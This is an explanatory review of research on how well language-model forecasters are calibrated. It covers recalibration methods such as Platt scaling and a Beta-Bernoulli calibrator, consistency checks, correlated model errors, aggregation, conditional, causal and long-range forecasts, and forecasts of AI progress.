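Studies differ on whether language models' forecasts are overconfident. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The expected calibration error of the raw forecasts ranged from 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.164 for the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.055 for the human forecasts, and the errors were mostly overconfidence. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in forecasts of football matches, with calibration curves that broadly follow the diagonal. However, it averaged the probabilities of seven model versions before drawing the curves. Averaging moderates the most extreme forecasts, so the individual models may still have been overconfident.

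The AIA Forecaster erred the other way, with forecasts too close to 50%. In one backtest, using only information up to July 2024, its model estimated the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record that August. It calculated that a record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against unknowns. The record stood. Some caution was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell in between, but the errors from habitually moving forecasts toward 50% add up over thousands of questions. Bots in the early Metaculus tournaments also stayed closer to 50% than the professional forecasters, who were willing to go below 2% or above 90%.

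These findings conflict less than they seem to. A single run with little information tends to be overconfident, while an average of several runs moves towards 50%. For example, runs of 95%, 90% and 40% average 75%, even if the first two found the decisive article and the third missed it. For Llama 3.3 70B, averaging ten runs lowered the ECE from 0.119 to 0.099. Information probably matters too. In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena results, GPT-5 had news and prices, and its calibration error was lower than the market price's. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the whole system, and an operator has to measure it again after changing the model or the scaffold.

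False memories seem to cause some of the overconfidence. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models released in 2026 what they remembered about 1,300 settled Polymarket questions, then had them forecast newer ones without search. For each new question, they checked what the model remembered about the ten most similar old ones. Compared with an outcome the model partly remembered, each one it misremembered was associated with about 0.02 more squared error on the new question, and each one it did not remember at all with about 0.007 more. For questions still open, they measured error as distance from the market price. This evidence is correlational, and a forecaster with search can correct some false memories. But if the pattern holds, the bias varies by subject, and a single correction for all forecasts will miss part of it.

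### Platt scaling

Platt scaling is the usual way to recalibrate forecasts. It turns a forecast p into a corrected forecast q by changing the log-odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

The operator fits a and b on settled questions. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them closer. The other number, b, shifts every forecast towards yes or no.

The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3 ≈ 1.73 and b = 0. A 70% forecast has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the logarithm of those odds is 0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of 4.34 and a corrected forecast of 81%. An operator whose forecasts are overconfident might need a = 0.7 instead, which would turn 70% into 64%.

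Raising a forecast from 70% to 81% reduces the squared error from 0.09 to 0.036 if the event happens and increases it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it doesn't. The change lowers the average error only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, which improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions is about as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FutureSearch's question set, and Platt scaling takes almost no computation.

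Platt scaling with a positive slope a never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can't improve discrimination. Dai and colleagues found that when one event that happened and one that didn't were chosen at random, Claude Sonnet 4's forecast was higher for the one that happened 72.3% of the time, both before and after Platt scaling.

### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues published a calibrator that can change the ranking of forecasts because it uses the question as well as another model's forecast. A small language model with about a billion parameters takes both and outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities, built from five beta distributions (a family of curves between 0 and 1). The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates the uncertainty in that forecast.

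The calibrator cannot learn the right spread from outcomes alone, because a narrow curve around 60% and a wide one with the same mean fit a single yes or no equally well. It therefore also learned to match the spread of human forecasts, taken from individual Metaculus users or from the movement of Polymarket prices over time. Training used 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling, and raised the ordering figure from 72.3% to 74.2%.

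The spread could also help an unattended service decide which forecasts to send to a person. Forecasts with a wider spread had larger errors, whereas the models' stated confidence was a poor guide. *LLM-SoccerArena* found stated confidence more useful. The share of matches in which the model's favoured result came true rose from 49.8% in the least confident group of forecasts to 73.1% in the most confident. Some football matches have an obvious favourite, which may make it easy to judge which forecasts are safe.

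### When the correction meets new questions

An operator who covers thousands of subjects will fit the correction on the questions that have settled and apply it to the rest. The AIA Forecaster report tested this on a small scale. The uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140. Platt scaling fitted on other questions from the same benchmark improved it to 0.1071, but fitting on the older set from Halawi and colleagues improved it only to 0.1104, about half the gain. The fixed value of √3 from earlier theoretical work gave 0.1076.

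Dai and colleagues got a worse result when they fitted corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied them unchanged to 3,208 Kalshi questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. Isotonic regression, the third method, fits a step function that never decreases.

| Correction | Brier, Metaculus and Polymarket | ECE | Brier, Kalshi | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
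| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Both standard methods did worse than no correction on Kalshi. A likely reason is that the share of questions that resolve yes varies between question sets. It was 29% for FutureSearch's questions and 42% for the full KalshiBench set. If the two sets differed only in this way, a forecast of 30% that was right for the first would have to be 43% for the second. A correction fitted on one set would therefore have the wrong b for the other.

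The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator carried over to the Kalshi questions, but its success may not extend far beyond them. Given only the question, with no forecast to correct, it scored 0.140 on the original set, better than Claude Sonnet 4's raw 0.146. Much of its skill therefore seems to come from having learned which kinds of question usually resolve no. The researchers also removed sport, weather and cryptocurrency from both sets, so the Kalshi questions differed from the original ones more in source than in subject. A firm's questions about its own suppliers would be a harder test.

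### Small probabilities

Suppose that each of 1,000 events has a true chance of 0.5%, and a forecaster gives them all 2%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than a perfect one by only

(0.02 − 0.005)² = 0.000225

Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 events whose true chance is 0.5%. A user who adds up the forecasts would expect 20 events, but only about five would happen. If insurance against a $1 million loss costs $10,000, it is worth buying at 2% but not at 0.5%, so a firm with 1,000 such risks would spend $10 million to avoid about $5 million in losses. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions would be about 0.015, which looks excellent, and the error would worsen the expected Brier score exactly as much as answering 50% when the true chance is 51.5%.

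The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is more sensitive. Forecasting 2% when the true chance is 0.5% loses about 0.8 points per question on average, roughly 18 times as much as forecasting 50% when the true chance is 51.5%. Even so, finding the error takes many settled questions. If the true chance were 2%, a set of about 150 questions would have no events less than 5% of the time, so seeing none would be evidence that 2% is too high. But if the true chance were 0.5%, only about half of such sets would have no events. Mistakes in resolving questions also distort scores most at these low probabilities.

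Recalibration can make small probabilities worse. The AIA Forecaster's correction turns 2% into 0.12%, so across 1,000 such forecasts the user in this example would expect about one event instead of 20, while five would still happen. The correction was designed to improve the average score, which an overshoot at 2% hardly affects. Most of its gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

Some bot builders cap their forecasts, for example by never going below 1% or above 99%. Metaculus wrote in spring 2026 that most prize winners do this, but its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered autumn 2025, found that 38% did. The share was 47% among the top 15 winners and 29% among the bottom half. In that survey, winners who capped tended to have better scores, but Metaculus's survey for spring 2026 found almost no correlation between capping and scores.

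Capping how extreme a bot's forecasts can be limits the points it loses to blunders. If a bot gives 99.9% instead of 99% and is right, it gains 0.9 points on the Metaculus scale, but if it is wrong, it loses an extra 230. The higher forecast improves the expected score only if the bot is wrong less than about once in 250 such questions. Few bots could be relied on to be that accurate, since misreading a date or unit is enough to cause a mistake.

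The cap prevents users from ranking rare risks, because a one-in-100 event and a one-in-10,000 event both appear at 1%. Capped forecasts for a thousand one-in-10,000 events would imply ten occurrences, when there would probably be none. A service could cap only the forecasts where it suspects a misreading, but it would need a way to identify them.

### Consistency checks

Some errors can be detected before any question settles. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives them 60% and 50%, and would buy bets at those prices, it would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns $1 whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns ten such rules into tests, asking each question separately so that a model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

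They measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could lock in against the forecaster, whatever the outcomes. For an event at p and its opposite at q, with the forecaster's prices following a standard logarithmic formula, the profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 50% and 60%, the formula gives about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, it gives nearly six times as much, although the sum of each pair is ten points away from 100%. The formula is stricter near the extremes because the odds differ much more between 1% and 11% than between 50% and 60%.

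The table gives six of the ten checks. The third column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check on questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and Brier score, first on those questions and then on questions written from news articles. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

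| Check | Rule | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same question reworded, same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both events | P(A and B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
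| Averaging over B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The condition check was the best guide to accuracy. If a bill has a 50% chance of leaving committee and a 40% chance of becoming law if it does, the chance of both must be 20%. A forecaster that gives 35% for both has at least one of the three probabilities wrong.

All ten checks together were a weaker guide to accuracy. Total inconsistency correlated with Brier score at 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rates on a college-level knowledge exam correlated with Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the pattern may only reflect that better models do better at everything. A second measure of inconsistency, based on standard deviations, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The forecasters were 2024 models in a few configurations, without search,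 and current systems may fail far fewer checks.

Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that wrote related questions, found the contradictions among its answers and adjusted them until the guaranteed profit disappeared. It improved on the checks it had corrected for, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. A forecaster can also pass most of the checks without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. That strategy fails the condition check because 50% × 50% is not 50%, which may help explain why that check is a better indicator of accuracy.

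For a service that forecasts many questions, consistency checks are more useful for flagging errors than for scoring forecasts. If the forecast for "by June" is higher than the forecast for "by December", at least one is wrong, and the service can rerun both. Related questions are hard to find, because 10,000 questions make about 50 million pairs. Paleka and colleagues had a model grade 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. Questions that differ only in a date or a number are easier to match, since a program can group them by their wording.

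### Shared mistakes

Probabilities that are individually correct can still mislead when they are added up. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, about 100 will happen, with a standard deviation of 9. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.05, because a recession or a war would affect many of them, the standard deviation is 68. A user who plans for 100 events would then often be badly wrong, even though each probability was correct.

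Forecast errors can also be correlated. If 200 forecasts of delivery delays rely on the same false report that a port strike has ended, they will all be too low. Asking five models will not help if the scaffold gives all five the same news summary.

Li, Li and Cong found a correlation of 0.62 between models' errors on recent Polymarket questions, with errors measured against outcomes. On that measure, two forecasters who both knew the exact chance of every event would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same surprising outcomes would count against both. The 0.62 therefore reflects chance as well as shared mistakes, and it understates how much a second model adds.

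Questions with fixed answers show whether models make the same mistakes, without the luck involved in forecasting. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers on similar benchmarks and found little variety among them, possibly because companies train on similar data. Choosing the most varied models for a vote removed some wrong answers. These figures may not transfer to forecasting, which also depends on searching and weighing news, but they make it unlikely that a group of models behaves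 like a panel of independent experts.

Learned weights might do better than a plain average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 models forecast Manifold questions without search, and used 94 that resolved after all the models' training cutoffs:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network fitted on 160 earlier questions | 0.264 |
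| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression fitted on the same 160 | 0.241 |

Douven argues that the fitted methods gain by using differences in the models' errors. The regression tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

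The scores suggest that much of the regression's gain came simply from avoiding large losses. The plain average was so overconfident that it scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and the regression barely beat that constant. The regression also beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, which fits this explanation. A formula that subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's scored 0.243, and its output always stays between 27% and 73%. Platt scaling applied to the average might have done as well, but the comparison did not include it.

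In a live service, the best weights would also change from question to question. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) lets each model choose its own weight by placing a stake. The payout is the stake times the margin by which the model's score beats the others', minus a penalty that grows with the square of the stake. The best stake is therefore proportional to the expected margin, or zero if the model expects to lose. On question-answering tests and one forecasting benchmark, this method matched those in which a central program sets the weights with access to the models' internal data. The models learn how much to stake from payouts on questions with known answers, so they have no record to learn from on a subject where no question has a known answer yet.

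## Forecasts that no market or panel can check

Recalibrating forecasts, weighting them in an average, and comparing models with human forecasters all require questions whose outcomes are known. Most of these questions are about public events within a few months. Many of the forecasts that language models could provide at low cost would be about other subjects, such as the effect of a policy or the state of the world in 2040, where there is much less evidence of their accuracy.

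### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander's example is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast. Prediction markets have to refund the traders in that case, which is one reason they have been slow to offer such questions.

A program can forecast an outcome both with and without a condition, and one of the two forecasts will always settle. But the user often cares more about the unlikely case. If 1,000 proposed policies each have a 5% chance of passing, about 50 of the forecasts that assume the policy passes will ever settle, compared with about 950 of those that assume it doesn't.

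FutureSearch already sells conditional forecasts. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes forecasting an outcome under each of two conditions in a single run, so that the forecasts stay consistent. The company used this to forecast when the US would lift a restriction on an AI model, assuming either a real security risk or an honest mistake by officials. A single unconditional forecast blends the two, weighting each by how likely its condition is.

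Suppose the restriction has an 80% chance of ending within six months if it was a mistake and a 10% chance if the risk is real. If both explanations are equally likely, the single forecast is 45%, which is far from the probability in either case.

The accuracy of such forecasts is less clear. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that the models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The models seemed partly to misunderstand the concept. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and still rank the models below top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the models compare with the average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

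Researchers have tested forecasts in simulated worlds, which they can replay as often as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) used Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60, gave 24 language models a written report on each, and then continued each game 1,000 times from that point with different random events. The share of replays in which an event happened estimates its true probability, so they could score forecasts against that share instead of a single yes or no.

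After its first forecast, each model received one true fact about the later game and forecast again. Where the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they got the size of the move wrong so often that the second forecasts were on average no better than the first. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

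The models did badly on ordinary Freeciv questions too, so this is weak evidence of a special problem with conditionals. They also had no search tools, and most ran on their lowest reasoning setting. Still, someone choosing a policy needs to know whether it raises a risk from 10% to 12% or to 30%, so errors in the size of an effect would matter a lot.

### Causal questions

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. A voter who asks about the economy under a Democratic win usually wants to know whether the win would cause harm. But voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may then stay bad whoever wins. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be:

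| Economy before the election | Chance | Democrats win | Bad economy a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 40% | 20% |

In this example, the election has no effect on the economy. Yet the chance of a bad economy a year later is 49% if the Democrats win and 29% if they lose, because a Democratic win is a sign that the economy was already bad. Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem for a party choosing a candidate. If a party would nominate a socialist only during a crisis that had already ruined its opponents, the socialist could look like the stronger candidate even if they were less likely to win under the same conditions.

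The experts Alexander interviewed suggest forecasting many branches. In the example, a forecaster would compare the two election results separately for a good and a bad starting economy and find no difference in either. It would then average the branches, weighting each by how likely that starting economy is overall. Adding other influences, such as a war, multiplies the branches. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would attempt.

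Alexander expects this to mean only a bit more spending on a program. At the $1.40 per question that top bot makers spent, one decision would cost about $1,400, and at FutureSearch's $8 it would cost about $8,200. A ministry could afford that, but a newspaper reader could not unless one run can answer many branches.

The method also depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out something that affects both the election and the economy, the distortion remains. If the forecaster holds fixed something the winner would change, such as tax rates, the estimate leaves out part of the effect the voter wants to know about. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. FutureSearch has a separate tool that forecasts the outcome of each option when the user controls the choice.

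Researchers can replay a game from a saved point, which they can't do with an election. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in an earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, copied Freeciv games at turn 60, changed one thing and played both versions on. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. Intervening in this way differs from observing the same change, because a civilization that becomes a republic by itself has already done the necessary research and is probably doing well anyway, whereas the edited one may not be.

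All nine models in the comparison gained from the information about the change, by an average of between 0.013 and 0.062. The researchers present these tests as demonstrations. IARPA's FOCUS programme had proposed much the same idea for human forecasters in 2017.

The November paper applied it to an epidemic simulator with regions of 5,000 people. The models had to forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. They were least accurate at 25% coverage and most accurate at 90%, presumably because the outbreak then dies out and is easier to forecast. This is slightly discouraging, since most real policies are closer to partial coverage. Without any vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations that used the same report.

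Alexander argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and the real world, even though the game is easier. No one has tested this. Randomised trials with unpublished results would be a more direct check, at least for medicines and social programmes.

### Long-range questions

A forecast for 2040 can't be scored until 2040, when the model that made it will be long out of use. Good Judgment pointed out that the longer-range questions on ForecastBench were still pending in spring 2026.

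If an event could happen at any time, some feedback on the forecast comes early. Suppose one forecaster gives a 7% chance to each of 1,000 independent events over 14 years and another gives 14%. If the yearly risk is constant, the first should expect about 15 events within three years and the second about 32, a large enough difference to tell whose forecasts are closer. But many long-range questions are about developments that take time. The project to end respiratory infections, which prompted Alexander's question about colds, does not plan to sell anything for at least five years.

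The usual substitute is a record on shorter questions, but when events are rare, such a record can barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic. A forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect record until one occurs, and there is an 82% chance that none occurs in ten years. Even if the first pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, that forecaster's total squared error is 1.00, compared with 0.98 for one who correctly said 2% every year.

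Good short-term records also don't settle long-term disagreements. According to the same essay, whose author belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, the group expected more drastic change from AI than the forecasters recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute, though both groups had been selected for accuracy on short-term questions.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that the ranking of language models can even reverse as the horizon lengthens. They asked models for a range of values for quantities in Freeciv games, such as a civilization's territory. Models with higher general ability gave better ranges at 30 turns ahead (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at 210 turns (−0.42). The abler models had projected early growth too far ahead, so the top of their range was far above the outcome when growth broke down.

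The same reversal appeared in records of Covid cases, US house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and measles. More capable models still looked better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, which hid the problem. The researchers mostly gave the models unlabelled numbers, without search. When they told the models that the series was Covid cases in a named country, the more capable models did better again, but naming the country did not help with hyperinflation.

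The later Freeciv tests by Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the reversal. More capable models gave better ranges at every horizon, though the longest was 150 turns instead of 210. The ranges were usually too low. At 150 turns, outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Both problems can occur together if models are often slightly too low and occasionally far too high. It is too early to conclude that more capable models are worse at long-range forecasting, but a short-term leaderboard is not enough to choose a model for it.

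### Agreement between forecasters

When no outcome is available, people often compare forecasts with one another. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's program estimated an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. That is close to FutureSearch's 7% and within the human superforecaster's range of 5–10%.

Such agreement does rule out some failures. If a program had misread the question or confused a date, its answer would probably stand out. But all three forecasters had access to the same public evidence, and the two programs may also use similar models, so all three can agree because they share a mistake.

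Lee and colleagues picked 940 questions about unlikely events in Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but all 24 models forecast too high on average, with means from 5% to 30%. Because the models all erred in the same direction, neither comparing them nor adding more forecasts of the same kind would have revealed the error. More capable models exaggerated less, and a full scaffold might do better.

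The cold forecasts could share an assumption about AI. FutureSearch explained that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose the chance of success is 40% with such an acceleration and 3.3% without it. A forecaster who gives the acceleration a 10% chance would then forecast 7%, while one who gives it a 30% chance would forecast 14%, even if they agree about vaccines and nasal sprays. Any forecast for 2040 that depends on technology has this problem, and showing the probabilities with and without the acceleration would be more useful than giving only the combined figure.

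Judging forecasts by agreement instead of outcomes can also confuse the people who publish them. *Introducing LEAP*, on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, needed a correction because it presented the answers to one question too much like forecasts of events, when the question was about what the panel itself would later think.

### Forecasts of AI progress

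Forecasts about AI are unusual in having a long record of missing in the same direction. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did.

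The pattern continued, as Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows by scoring forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
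| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row refers to the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

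Some of the low forecasts may still turn out right under the question's rules. An earlier survey question covered solutions by 2027 and counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepted the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2%, because the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication. The September solution therefore can't qualify before late 2028. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirms that the institute had paid nothing by December. Mayland's 2% will probably score well, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast of what AI could do by 2027. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median.

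Some experts told Alexander that AI forecasts have no special problem, and there is a reasonable case for this. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and most of the misses in the table are not independent because they come from one mistake. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and many forecasters, including him, assumed it would fall back halfway to the old trend. Forecasters can also learn from this mistake. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected it at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found median forecasts mostly close, with 40% forecast and 40.7% achieved on FrontierMath.

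Some forecasts have also been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very fast progress, a figure later revised to 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates the length of research task that AI can finish in practice, by a factor of 33 compared with OpenAI's internal data.

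A single mistake is a less convincing excuse for 2026, when forecasters knew about the faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had accounted for that trend in her January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by December, but by early March she thought her number was much too low. The summer's 5% estimate came even later.

Language models may have underestimated AI progress partly because of habits that win short-term contests. Metaculus's prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is good advice for a question about next month's legislation but poor advice for one about a technology that is speeding up. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment calls machines "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse, but human superforecasters also underestimated AI progress.

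### What users do with the numbers

Alexander asked both programs how likely the US and China are to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put much of their money and effort into pursuing such a treaty, and the forecasts did not change his mind. He explains on Astral Codex Ten that the question seemed outside what the programs are good at, and that AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before. He also admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

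His reasons are better than he makes them sound, but they don't make the treaty likelier than forecast. The forecasters are known to underestimate how fast AI improves, but a treaty depends mostly on two governments. The Micropolis results even weakly suggest that 1% could be too high. More importantly, the forecasts did not estimate how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, which is what a donor needs to know. Raising it from 1% to 2% might be worth a great deal if the treaty prevented a catastrophe. No current test comes close to showing that a program can estimate a campaign's effect when both the probability and the change are this small.

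De Neufville argues that a single probability is rarely enough for decision-makers, who also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it more or less so, and how the alternatives compare. He expects automated forecasters to help because they can work through many alternatives that would take a human panel too much time and money. Human platforms have been weak at explaining their forecasts. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* describes them as producing good combined forecasts but comments of very uneven quality.

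Reasons also give the user something to check when the outcome is decades away. A doctor could confirm that colds fell only modestly during the lockdowns. It is harder to check how much each reason affected the forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that Merrill and colleagues tested, forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its explanation included the right consideration, that a currency reform might stop the inflation. A reader could easily have found the explanation sensible, but the forecast followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

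Most documented use by institutions involves human forecasters. Good Judgment supplies forecasts to governments, charities and companies, and Google DeepMind once used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models. Trading is the clearest use of automated forecasts so far, and traders usually learn the outcome quickly. The *Financial Times* has tested an automated forecaster on interest rates, which falls short of relying on one. Alexander's examples of businesses consulting programs before a product launch, or defence analysts quoting them in presentations, are predictions rather than current uses.

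Alexander thinks people may accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person, because they have learned from science fiction to expect it. If so, people could come to trust these forecasts well before there is evidence that they are accurate on the kinds of question in this section. He also expects people who work on AI safety to be easier to persuade than politicians, so forecasts of AI progress would quickly influence grants and policy. His own response to the treaty forecasts suggests that even people who work on AI safety will not accept every forecast.
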